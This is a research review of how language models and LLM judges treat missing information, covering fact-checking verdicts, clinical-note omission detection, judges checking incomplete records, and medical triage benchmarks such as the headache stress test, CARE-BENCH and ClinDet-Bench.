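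On the proceedings, giving the models the rule had opposite effects. Qwen answered "unknown" every time, even with both full indexes. Gemma answered "no" almost every time and was wrong about every incomplete extract. Adding step-by-step reasoning helped both models, but partial lists remained difficult. With it, Haiku got 100% right with both indexes, 98% with one index and 28% with a selection of titles. Gemma's scores were 100%, 94% and 3%. Qwen did much better with a certificate, at 93%, 100% and 92%, so a small model can do the task.

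One of the drug-label questions is whether the "Warnings and Precautions" section for atropine contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model sees the whole section, a single subsection, or the "Highlights" at the front of the label, which carry a notice that they don't include all the information needed to use the drug. With the rule and reasoning, the models correctly answered "unknown" to 85–100% of the questions with Highlights. This fits the results from the invented pairs, where the models also did well when the text was explicitly incomplete.

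### "Refuted" and "not enough information"

Automated fact-checkers usually label a claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Labeling a claim "refuted" just because the evidence doesn't address it is much the same mistake as over-closure.

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, found that systems answered "refuted" too often on AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims from fact-checking websites. These errors don't clearly show that the systems treated missing evidence as refutation, because nearly 60% of AVeriTeC's training claims are refuted, and a system that favoured the most common label would make the same errors. Usmanova and colleagues also suggest that fragments of evidence often look contradictory. In one example, a claim that a vaccine candidate reduced symptomatic Covid-19 by 90% was true, but the system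 had retrieved a figure of 70% from a different arm of the trial and answered "refuted". That error looks more like a scope mismatch than a response to missing evidence.

On scientific claims and informal posts about climate, the language models more often erred by answering "not enough information". Sometimes the fault lies in retrieval rather than the model's judgment. For a post about ice caps disappearing, the system retrieved an unrelated document about sea-surface temperature. "Not enough information" was the right verdict on that document, but it counts as an error because the claim's correct label is "supported".

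The same problem makes it hard to interpret a result for a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. On 63 AVeriTeC claims, its accuracy was 81% with no evidence, 38% with evidence from a simple keyword-based search and 87% with evidence chosen by human annotators. Poor evidence can therefore be worse than none. But the published scores for this test aren't broken down by verdict, so it's unclear whether the model wrongly treated missing information as refutation or correctly reported that the evidence was useless.

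In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C (2026) gave three language models the same five sentences of evidence for each of 2,035 scientific and clinical claims. Qwen3 8B answered "not enough evidence" for 34% of the claims that the source supported, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 24%. Mistral 7B tended toward the opposite error, answering "support" for 179 of the 1,025 claims that lacked enough evidence, compared with 65 for Llama and 35 for Qwen.

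All three models rarely treated a lack of evidence as a contradiction. By the published rates, Qwen and Llama each did this for at most about a dozen of the 1,025 claims, and Mistral for about 20 to 30. This contrasts sharply with the over-closure in CROWN-QA. One reason may be that the prompt told the models to answer "contradict" only when the evidence clearly contradicted the claim. Another may be that a few sentences from a scientific paper look less like a complete list than a set of titles does. The dataset may also have made the two kinds of claim easier to tell apart, because every "contradict" claim came from one source collection and every "not enough evidence" claim from another, so they may differ in other ways.

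An older type of classifier in the same study did turn missing evidence into contradiction. It labelled 531 of the 1,025 claims "contradict" and 447 "support". For each evidence sentence, the classifier gave probabilities that the sentence supported the claim, contradicted it or was neutral. Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues then weighted the sentences by relevance, added up the support and contradiction, and discarded the neutral part:

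P(support) = S / (S + C)

where S is the total for support and C the total for contradiction. The claim counted as supported if this figure reached 0.52, and as contradicted if C / (S + C) did. For one claim, 97% of the weighted probability was neutral. The remaining 3% split roughly 1.65 to 1.35 in favour of support, which gives 0.55, so the verdict was "support".

Most of these errors therefore came from the formula, and the classifier had often found the sentences neutral. The researchers discarded the neutral part to stop four irrelevant sentences from outweighing one relevant one. But they chose the threshold using only claims that the evidence supported or contradicted, so the tuning did not penalise failures to answer "not enough evidence".

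They also tried a cautious rule that accepted "support" or "contradict" only when the classifier and a language model agreed. With Qwen, the rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts but replaced 133 right ones with "not enough evidence". Like the cautious prompt in CROWN-QA, it made the system decline more often but did not improve its judgment of when to decline.

### LLMpedia's rule for its judge

One way to prevent false refutations is to forbid them in the prompt. In LLMpedia, Saeed and Razniewski told the judge that "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence" and that it must never label a claim "refuted" merely because the evidence doesn't mention it. In one of the prompt's three worked examples, the claim is that a school opened in 1920 and the evidence gives 1850, so the verdict is "refuted". In another, the evidence mentions only that the school is in Paris and offers art programmes,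 so the verdict is "insufficient".

Saeed and Razniewski assert that without this rule a naive judge would inflate the rate of false claims. That is plausible, but they did not run the judge with and without the rule, so the size of the effect is unknown. The closest measurement comes from CROWN-QA, where giving models the rule lowered over-closure by 10 to 31 percentage points. But CROWN-QA used a different task, and its rule also explained when a negative answer was justified.

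The judge in LLMpedia did not always follow its instructions and sometimes labeled a claim "refuted" because the evidence didn't mention it. A program changed 2.3% of the initial "refuted" verdicts to "insufficient" because the judge's explanation contained a phrase such as "does not mention". The program would have missed the same mistake worded differently. A human expert who reviewed 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia disagreed with 6 of the 33 "refuted" verdicts but only 2 of the 33 "insufficient" ones. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the lower agreement on "refuted" to the difficulty of deciding whether evidence contradicts a claim or just fails to mention it.

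The rule makes no exception for complete sources. Suppose the claim is that Benjamin Franklin was a US president, and the evidence is a full list of presidents. Franklin's absence from the list shows that the claim is false, but the rule requires "insufficient", which is under-closure. This probably does little harm when the evidence is an encyclopedia article or a news page, since these are rarely presented as complete. But it would be a bad rule for checking whether a name is on an official register.

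### Whether the error has one direction

The direction of the error depends on the model, the prompt and the material, and a single model can err in both directions. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, gave Llama 3.1 8B 500 claims from AVeriTeC. It answered "not enough evidence" for 47% of them from memory alone, but for only 2.4% as part of a system that retrieved evidence. Its "refuted" verdicts rose from 27% to 67%. The two set-ups used different prompts and steps, so the evidence may not explain the whole change. In the study by Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues, the same model had evidence for every claim and answered "not enough evidence" for 60% of them, when the correct share was 50%.

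A cautious verdict also doesn't mean that the model has reasoned well about the missing information. One claim in AVeriTeC is that Sean Connery wrote to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. Llama had to answer from memory and could not search, but it answered "not enough evidence" and explained that a thorough search had found no credible source. The verdict was reasonable for a model that didn't know, but a reader who believed the explanation would take the supposed search as evidence against the claim.

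CROWN-QA comes closest to showing a consistent direction, since all three models leaned towards "no" on the invented pairs when they had no rule. This lean did not always carry over to real documents. With the same prompt, Qwen wrongly answered "unknown" to 65% of the questions for which it had both full conference indexes, but wrongly answered "no" to only 26% of those for which it had a selection of titles. The most stable finding is that, on the real proceedings, a selection of titles led to at least as many false "no" answers as a complete index of one collection, for every model and prompt that Min and colleagues tried.

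## Do judges of text penalise omissions or overlook them?

LLM judges mostly overlook omissions when nothing directs them to the gap. Every question in CROWN-QA named the item to look for, which made the task easier. A judge reviewing a summary or a medical note gets no such hint, so it has to work out what the text should contain before it can see that something is missing. Judges do mark text down for missing information when the text makes a claim that is absent from the evidence they are given.

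### Clinical notes with one fact removed

Some doctors use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether LLM judges can catch these omissions. The judge reads the consultation transcript alongside the note and reports any problems.

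If the transcript mentions an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin and the note leaves it out, the note is faulty. Unlike with the electrician's CV, the judge doesn't have to infer what the omission means.

Fox and colleagues first needed notes with a known fact missing. They couldn't use clinicians' notes as the standard, because an AI audit of 98 of them found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every one. They had models extract a list of facts from each transcript and repair the note to match the list, then made a copy of the repaired note with one fact removed. Removing a fact was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed a later check, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

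The finished benchmark has 500 pairs of notes. In 298 pairs, the flawed note lacks a fact that the clean note contains. In the other 202, the flawed note has one added or altered fact. The consultations came from actors, simulations and fiction, not from real patients.

Fox and colleagues scored the judges in two ways. The first is paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge gives the flawed note a lower score than its clean twin, with ties counting as half. For one judge, the note with the omission scored lower in 27% of pairs and the same in 63%, so its paired discrimination was 0.27 + 0.63/2, or 0.585. A judge that guessed would get 0.5. This measure shows whether the omission affects the score, but a hospital has no clean twin to compare a note with. The second measure is therefore how often a judge flags a single note that has an omission, compared with how often it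 flags a complete one.

The table gives both measures for four versions of the judge. The first two columns of figures are paired discrimination.

| What the judge checks, and how it answers | Added or altered fact | Omitted fact | Flags notes with an omission | Flags complete notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, yes or no | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy, 0 to 10 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
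| Accuracy and completeness, yes or no | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness, 0 to 10 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |

Fox and colleagues also asked each version eight times and combined the answers. Across all eight set-ups, paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

Half of these set-ups told the judge to check only that the transcript supported the note. An empty note would literally pass that test, so their scores near 0.5 on omissions are unsurprising. The results for judges told to look for missing information are more informative. The best of them scored 0.634, but at its fixed threshold it flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

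These figures come from one GPT-family model with no reasoning allowance. On a smaller set of pairs, a generous reasoning allowance raised one version from 0.570 to 0.670 on omissions. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did better, but still missed most of the faulty notes. It flagged 19.9% of the notes with omissions and 2.1% of the complete ones, and its paired discrimination was 0.683 on omissions against 0.961 on added or altered facts.

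*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) found similar results when it measured how well judges separate complete from incomplete answers to medical questions. The measure, AUC, is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, so 0.5 is chance. AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56 on one dataset and from 0.50 to 0.66 on another. A model with extra biomedical training did no better than a general one.

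*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar weakness outside medicine. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters reviewed answer keys with planted mistakes and were six to seven times better at catching extra items than missing ones. When the keys were lists of synonyms, the models proposed additions to complete lists more often than they recovered missing words from incomplete ones.

Doctors may not share this tendency to miss omissions more often than other errors. In a study of AI-drafted messages to patients, which Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the other planted errors. The comparison is loose because the task was different.

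### Listing the facts and checking each one

Fox and colleagues tried five kinds of remedy that left the basic task unchanged: telling the judge to check completeness, changing the answer format, asking eight times, rewording the prompt, and letting a program called GEPA rewrite it. Most of these made the judge flag either more or fewer notes of every kind.

Explicitly asking the judge to look for omissions did help a little, but only removing its permission to ignore them did not. A judge already in commercial use had a prompt stating that omissions were not errors. Deleting that exclusion lowered detection slightly, from 16.4% to 13.1%, while adding an instruction to report significant omissions raised it to 25.6%. The judge flagged 12.1% of the complete notes with every version of the prompt.

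Changing the task helped more. Two methods have the model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appears in the note. The first is a pipeline in which one model call extracts the facts without seeing the note, a second discards weak facts and grades the rest by severity, and a third checks each fact against the note. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent. It caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and flagged 2.7% of the complete ones.

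The second method puts the whole procedure into one prompt. GEPA had generated this prompt during its search, but it performed poorly at the time because the judge had no room to reason through the instructions. With a reasoning allowance, the judge caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. This method cost about a tenth as much per note as the pipeline, but it gave only a score, whereas the pipeline identified the missing fact.

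The list of facts accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers added the pipeline's list to an ordinary judge's prompt but still asked for a single score, paired discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786. One reason is that one missing fact out of about 38 barely changes an overall score. The average complete note covered 95.3% of the listed facts, and the average note with an omission covered 92.9%. At the same rate of false alarms, flagging any missing critical fact caught 2.7 times as many omissions as setting a threshold on the percentage covered.

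The researchers give two reasons to doubt that the pipeline does well because it repeats the steps that created the benchmark. A separate fact-checking recipe, with its own prompts and facts extracted by a different model, reached a similar paired score. A physician also read ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and sided with the pipeline every time. However, ten notes is a small sample, and the physician was an author of the study.

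The results on real notes from commercial scribes are less encouraging. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 22.4% of the notes in which an earlier audit had found nothing wrong. Some of those flagged in the second group may contain omissions that the audit missed, since real notes leave out more than the repaired ones do. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2% of the two groups respectively, and needed a new threshold before it was usable.

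Both methods also missed nearly all omissions when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such cases, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. It's debatable whether these are all failures, because someone who read the entire note could still find the fact. But the other mention was usually under a different heading, where a doctor checking one section might miss it.

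### Why a gap is hard to notice

A judge can't quote an omission from a note the way it can quote an invented dose or a wrong date. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) studied this difficulty in a much simpler task in *AbsenceBench*. They gave a model a complete document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, and asked it to list exactly what was missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. A simple program could do the task perfectly by comparing the two versions.

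Researchers removed items from poems, code and sets of numbers, then asked 14 models to list what was missing. None could do this reliably. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning had the best average F1 score, 71.2%. F1 combines the share of missing items a model lists with the share of its listed items that are really missing. The model scored 95.4% on numbers and 87.3% on poems, but only 30.9% on code, where no model exceeded 40%. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code.

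Removing fewer lines made the task harder. Fu and colleagues suggest that heavier deletion leaves longer unbroken gaps, which a model can fill by continuing to copy from the original. If so, a document with a single missing fact, as in the clinical notes, may be close to the hardest case.

Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the design behind most language models) draws on earlier text. Each piece of text has a "key", and the model gives more weight to pieces whose keys match its current query. An inserted line can be found through its key, but a deleted line has no key in the edited copy, so the model must instead check each line of the original for a match in the copy.

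To test this, Fu and colleagues put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%. A row of ten underscores also helped, but less.

This fits the attention hypothesis but doesn't establish it. The marker gives the model something to attend to, but it also shows how many gaps there are and where, which would make the task easier for almost any reader. The weaker effect of the underscores suggests that the marker's meaning matters too. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are probably out of date. Even a perfect score from a newer model would leave open, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, whether it could detect omissions without the original text, which the benchmark supplies but a judge often doesn't have.

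In this report's terms, the marker turns silence into a stated unknown, so a judge may be more likely to notice a missing licence on a form marked "Licence: not recorded" than on a CV that leaves it out. But adding such markers to the clinical notes would require finding the omissions first.

### Claims the judge cannot check

Judges behave quite differently when the text makes a claim but information is missing from the evidence. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave a judge the same answers with different evidence and asked it to find errors. The answers came from assistants that write from retrieved passages, and human annotators had marked the real errors. In one condition the judge saw a "placebo", the source for a different item of the same type and length.

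| Evidence the judge saw | Real errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 12.4 |
| Placebo source | 76% | 20.9 |
| True source | 92% | 7.5 |

The complaint counts are high partly because the researchers ran the judge three times and kept every complaint from any run. The 12.4 also comes from a larger set of error-free answers than the other two figures. Even so, the judge flagged more text with the placebo than with no source, whereas it would have flagged about the same amount if it had recognised the placebo as irrelevant. Kumar and colleagues think some of the extra complaints matched real errors by chance.

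The judge's complaints were partly reasonable. A source should support an answer written from it, so the lack of support was a fair objection if the placebo passages were taken to be the right source. But those passages did not show that the answer was wrong, and a careful reviewer would have suspected a mix-up.

In a further test, the judge was given the right document without the sentences closest to the answer's claims, and its false complaints nearly tripled. Those sentences made up only 11% of the source, but when the judge was given them alone, it found almost as many errors as with the whole document. So the judge apparently flagged correct claims because the sentences that would have supported them were missing.

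The same thing happened with news summaries when the judge saw an incomplete account of the article. The judge flagged 80% of the correct sentences when it had no evidence, 31% when it had the article, and 85% when it had a good human-written summary instead of the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge treated any detail missing from the human summary as unsupported, although two good summaries of the same article often include different details. This resembles the over-closure in CROWN-QA, where models treated a highlights digest as a full list. The judge still flagged 70% of the correct sentences when it had both the article and the human summary.

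A reference answer did help when each question had only one correct answer and the reference was therefore complete for what the question asked. On these questions, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on right and wrong answers) rose from 0.645 with no evidence to 0.919 with the reference.

A stronger model did not solve the problem. Three judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, flagged 73–80% of the text of error-free answers when they didn't have the source, and 25–57% when they did.

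Such complaints make answers worse when another model acts on them. In one experiment, models revised their answers after feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the user's instructions. The share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the models to revise without any feedback, the share rose to 87%.

### Gaps in an official record

An incomplete record can also make a judge too lenient. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to check whether answers cited technical standards that were still in force. The documents were RFCs, which set out how the internet works and sometimes replace one another. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of an older and a newer document, usually with a line from a record of replacements.

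The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record. This produced 24 answers that cited a replaced document whose replacement was missing from the record. The table shows how many of these each judge caught for the right reason.

| What the judge saw besides the two texts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
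| "In force" | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| "No replacement recorded" | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| "In force", labelled as an unverified note | 18 | 24 | 17 | 2 |
| "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete | 22 | 23 | 17 | 5 |

The judges could work out most of the replacements from the texts, but they stopped doing so when the record seemed to give the answer. This is understandable for the "in force" line, because it was false and the judges had no warning. The line "no replacement recorded" was true, but every judge still caught fewer outdated citations with it than with no record at all.

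How far that line should move a judge depends on how complete the record is. Suppose the judge is 90% sure from the texts that the newer document has replaced the older one. If the record lacks half of all replacements, as this one did, a replaced document has a 50% chance of getting the line, while a current document always gets it. The odds of a replacement then fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, a probability of 82%, and the judge should still object. If the record lacked only 5% of replacements, the probability would fall to 31%, and passing the citation would be reasonable. Nobody had told the judges how complete the record was, so they may have assumed it was nearly complete.

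A warning about the record restored most of the catches for every judge except Gemma, though Claude had lost too few for its recovery to be statistically reliable. The warning also brought back false flags. Shah and colleagues included 48 correct answers citing a document that a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 flagged none of these with the "in force" line and 8 after the warning, the same number as with no record. Shah and colleagues conclude that the judges seemed to return to relying on the texts, without learning to weigh them against the record.

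The reply format may have hidden some doubts. In a follow-up, the researchers let judges report a conflict between the record and the texts. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, most of which it had previously passed without comment. The other three judges rarely or never used the option.

In this study the omission helped the answer, because the missing information would have counted against it, whereas the electrician's missing information would count in the applicant's favour. A judge that mistakes an incomplete source for a complete one will therefore score an answer too high if its fault is unrecorded, and an applicant too low if their licence is unlisted.

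### Answers from an "unknown source"

The evidence that judges penalise a stated unknown is weaker than it first appears. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers, each with an invented label saying where it came from. They then swapped the labels and measured how much the judges' choices changed. They report that judges most preferred answers labelled as the work of an expert, followed by a human, a language model and an unknown source.

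When GPT-4o judged 100 pairs of explanations of factual topics, swapping the labels "human" and "unknown" changed how often it chose the first answer by 7 percentage points, in favour of "human". Swapping "expert" and "unknown" changed it by 18 points. Swapping "language model" and "unknown" changed it by only 4 points, and by 3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With 100 pairs, differences this small could be noise. On creative writing, both judges favoured "human" over "language model" by slightly more than over "unknown", which doesn't quite fit the ranking.

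The labels also described human answers as "written" but those from a language model or an unknown source as "generated", so a judge could have read the unknown label as a hint that a machine had produced the answer. Marioriyad and colleagues report no results for unlabelled answers, so their figures can't show whether the unknown label lowered an answer's standing or the other labels raised it.

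When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash acted as judges, their explanations never mentioned the source labels, even when swapping the labels changed the verdict. A recruiter who relied on a judge's written reasons could therefore miss a penalty for a note such as "licence status not recorded".

### How one judge can make both mistakes

A judge penalises an omission when something leads it to check for a particular fact and it counts the fact's absence from the text as a "no". If it never checks for the fact, it overlooks the omission. The same judge can easily do both, depending on what the prompt asks.

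Merely mentioning completeness in a judge's instructions can make it flag more texts without making it better at telling complete texts from incomplete ones. In the clinical-note benchmark, adding completeness to the instructions of the yes-or-no judge raised the share of complete notes it wrongly flagged from 8.9% to 31.8%, and it still passed about 60% of the notes with an omission. If half of all notes had an omission, a flag from this judge would raise the probability of one from 50% to only 56%. A flag from the pipeline would raise it to 90%.

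Fox and colleagues saw the effect even more clearly on medical texts labelled by physicians. Each text was either correct or contained one wrong statement, none had a planted omission, and the judge had no transcript to compare them with. With the completeness instruction added, the judge flagged 72.9% of the correct texts, up from 52.8%. It also flagged more of the faulty texts, but became no better at distinguishing them from the correct ones.

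Checking facts one by one helps the judge find omissions, but whoever lists the facts decides which omissions count. One method in the same study checked each note against about 62 facts from the transcript and flagged it if any was missing. No real note contains that many, so the method flagged 98.7% of the complete notes. The pipeline avoided this by flagging a note only when a critical fact was missing. When the researchers extended this rule to secondary facts, the pipeline caught 59.0% of the notes with omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the complete ones.

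None of these experiments shows a judge four versions of the same case in which a fact is stated, denied, omitted and said to be unknown. The clinical-note benchmark compares notes that state a fact with notes that omit it, but its altered notes come from a separate batch. The study of source labels includes a version that says the information is unknown, but reports nothing about omitting it. So these experiments don't measure how much an applicant's score would drop for not mentioning a licence, or whether the drop would be unwarranted.

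They do suggest that whether a judge penalises an omission would depend on the question it is asked. A judge asked "How strong is this application?" might not notice that a licence is never mentioned, while one asked "Does the applicant hold a licence?" has to look for it. If the application doesn't mention a licence and the judge can answer only "met" or "not met", it will probably choose "not met". An experimenter could test this by running the four versions twice, once with each question.

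## What happens in medical triage when facts are missing?

When important facts are missing, language models often assign a patient too little urgency, or recommend a level of care when they should first ask a question. This can come from the same inference that lowers an electrician's score for an unlisted licence, but the effect is the opposite. Doctors call a finding negative when a symptom or sign is absent, which is usually good news. If a triage system treats an unmentioned dangerous symptom as absent, it in effect records a negative finding and makes the patient look healthier than they may be.

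*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* gives the example of a 41-year-old woman who tells an online triage tool that she has had a headache since the day before. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds, that it was the worst of her life, or that it began as she lifted a suitcase. Those details suggest a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain), but the tool doesn't check for them. It suggests a tension headache or migraine, mentions a bleed only when prompted, advises against a lumbar puncture (a test of the spinal fluid) and assigns her to routine follow-up.

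If a patient reports a new headache but doesn't say it came on suddenly, her silence is some evidence against a brain bleed. Suppose that one in 100 people who report a new headache has a bleed, that half of those with a bleed mention a sudden onset without being asked, and that nobody without a bleed reports one. A silent patient's chance of having a bleed is then about 0.5%, down from 1%. But if missing a bleed is 1,000 times as harmful as investigating a healthy patient, investigation is worthwhile whenever the chance is above about 0.1%. So a triage tool could interpret her silence correctly and still be wrong to send her to routine follow-up. It could instead ask how quickly the pain came on, which would take very little effort.

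### The headache stress test

To show that this happens at scale, *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* cites a result from *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts* (Auger and Scott, 2026). The result concerns decisions about medical tests, not urgency. When GPT-5.2 was asked whether a patient needed a CT scan, an MRI scan or a lumbar puncture, the rate at which it answered "inappropriate to decide" rose only from 5.2% to 13.8% as the history shrank to 20% of its full content. For the smaller GPT-5-mini, the rate rose from 3.5% to 7.2%.

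Auger and Scott simulated consultations with patients who had one of 33 causes of headache or facial pain. A scripted doctor asked all the standard questions in some transcripts and as few as a fifth in others. If how the pain began wasn't mentioned in a transcript, the doctor usually hadn't asked, so the omission was very weak evidence about the symptom.

It's hard to say how often the models should have declined to decide, since a doctor with only a fifth of the history might reasonably order a scan instead. But they clearly should have declined for patients with a suspected bleed whose transcripts omitted when the pain began. Whether these patients need a lumbar puncture depends partly on whether 12 hours have passed since onset. Both models still gave definite answers for or against the procedure.

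The results for urgency are more worrying. The models had to choose between emergency care, review within 48 hours, routine follow-up within six months and self-management. Auger and Scott counted either of the last two as unsafe for seven conditions that threaten life or sight. GPT-5.2 made an unsafe choice for 7.0% of these patients when given the full history and 42.9% when given a fifth of it. GPT-5-mini's rate rose from 9.3% to 54.8%. Each level of completeness included only about 40 such patients, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the increases are too large to be due to chance.

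Auger and Scott conclude that the models equate absence of evidence with absence of disease. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Most headaches are harmless, so a model that ignored the gaps and went by what is common would also choose low urgency. Every transcript also ended with a statement that the neurological examination was normal, and this reassurance may have influenced the models more when they had little other information. Testing a version in which the patient said the pain came on gradually would help distinguish these explanations. If the models gave that patient the same urgency as one who hadn't mentioned the onset, they would be treating silence about the onset much like a denial that it was sudden.

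The unsafe rate is also measured only on real emergencies, so a model that sent every patient with an incomplete history to hospital would get a perfect score. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* argues that tests should count unnecessary escalation too, because it crowds emergency departments and makes staff less responsive to alarms.

### Knowing when to ask

The headache test had no option to ask the patient for more information. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) includes that option, along with advising self-care or monitoring, recommending a non-urgent appointment, and recommending urgent care. In each case, the patient discloses information in up to three stages, and the right action can change from one stage to the next. If a patient says only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", the model should ask for more information. If the patient then reports weakness on one side of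 the body, they need emergency care.

Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 269 of these stages. At 74 of them, the right action was to ask for more information, and the models did so 19.0% of the time on average. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. When the patient had disclosed enough to choose a level of care, the models took the right action on average about 56% of the time without the instruction and about 67% with it.

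The 33.5% is not the share of replies that contained a question, because a second model, GPT-5.5, assigned each reply to a single action and many replies mixed several. In one reply to the dizzy user, ChatGPT advised sitting down and sipping water and listed the signs that should prompt an emergency call before asking whether the room was spinning. Hua and colleagues argue that someone who is dizzy may not get as far as the question. That's a fair criticism, but asking late is different from failing to notice that information was missing.

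The most common mistake at these 74 stages was recommending a non-urgent appointment too early. With the instruction, this accounted for 338 of the 541 wrong actions. Whether such advice is too cautious or not cautious enough is debatable. The dizzy user doesn't need an appointment next week if they just skipped lunch, but waiting that long would be dangerous if they were having a stroke.

The models also differed widely around these averages. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 recommended professional care at 57% of the stages that didn't yet call for it, and failed to recommend it at only 5.5% of the stages that did. For Gemini Pro, the figures were 15% and 64%. A doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee checked the correct answers, so experienced doctors might dispute some of them, but probably not enough to explain differences this large.

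Asking more questions doesn't always help. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* cites a benchmark in which prompting a model to gather more history lowered its diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%. But it also cites a randomised study of 13,917 people in which systems that interviewed users systematically before diagnosing did better than those that let the user lead. A question is useful if its answer could change what the patient should do next.

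### Verdicts that a missing fact cannot change

A verdict is determinable if it would be the same whatever the missing facts were, like the low-risk verdict in Vera Zúñiga's chest-pain example. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise this, using 16 points-based medical scores with fixed thresholds. One of them, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives two points for a previous stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older. A total of two or more means high risk.

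Suppose nobody has recorded whether a patient has high blood pressure. The missing fact doesn't matter if the patient has had a stroke, which is enough to put them at high risk, or if they have no other risk factors, because high blood pressure alone is not enough. But if heart failure is the only known risk factor, the total could be one or two, and the patient is at high risk only if they also have high blood pressure.

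In general, let S_min and S_max be the lowest and highest totals that the known facts allow, and T the threshold. The verdict is determinable if

S_min ≥ T or S_max < T

and undeterminable if S_min < T ≤ S_max. Vera Zúñiga's software computes such ranges automatically.

Watanabe and colleagues wrote 94 cases and asked eight models whether each patient met the threshold. The possible answers were "Met", "Not met" and "Unable to determine". They tested each model only on the scores it had explained correctly, so wrong answers were unlikely to come from not knowing the rules. With complete information, the models were right at least 93% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when information was missing. The cautious prompt asked the model to think step by step and to choose "Unable to determine" if unsure, and warned that mistakes would send the user to prison.

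| Model | Determinable, plain prompt | Determinable, cautious prompt | Undeterminable, plain prompt | Undeterminable, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 85 | 11 | 57 |
| o3-pro | 97 | 97 | 34 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 82 | 86 | 57 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 100 | 43 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 93 | 57 | 77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81 | 62 | 64 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89 | 89 | 32 | 43 |
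| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 72 | 62 | 69 |

Most of the models were much better at giving a verdict when the known facts were enough to decide the case than at withholding one when they weren't. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.2 gave a definite verdict in nearly nine out of ten cases where none was possible. Asking it to think step by step, without the warning, raised its accuracy on these cases from 11% to 57%.

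The cautious prompt improved every model's accuracy on undeterminable cases. On determinable ones, six of the eight models did at least as well as before, and only Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 got worse. These results don't support Watanabe and colleagues' conclusion that reducing premature verdicts inevitably increases unnecessary abstention. The researchers do report a negative correlation between the two kinds of accuracy, but it pools all the models and prompts, so it partly reflects differences between models. Each model was tested on only about 30 cases of each kind or fewer, so small changes may be noise. Still, caution seems to have done less harm here than in CROWN-QA, perhaps because a points score gives the model an exact way to check whether a missing fact matters.

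A physician also classified the 125 wrong answers that the models gave when told to think step by step without the warning. In 102 of them (81.6%), the model had assumed a plausible value for a missing item and based its verdict on it. In 18 (14.4%), it had responded to the missing information itself, either by answering "Unable to determine" or by choosing the more serious verdict as a precaution. The other five fit neither category.

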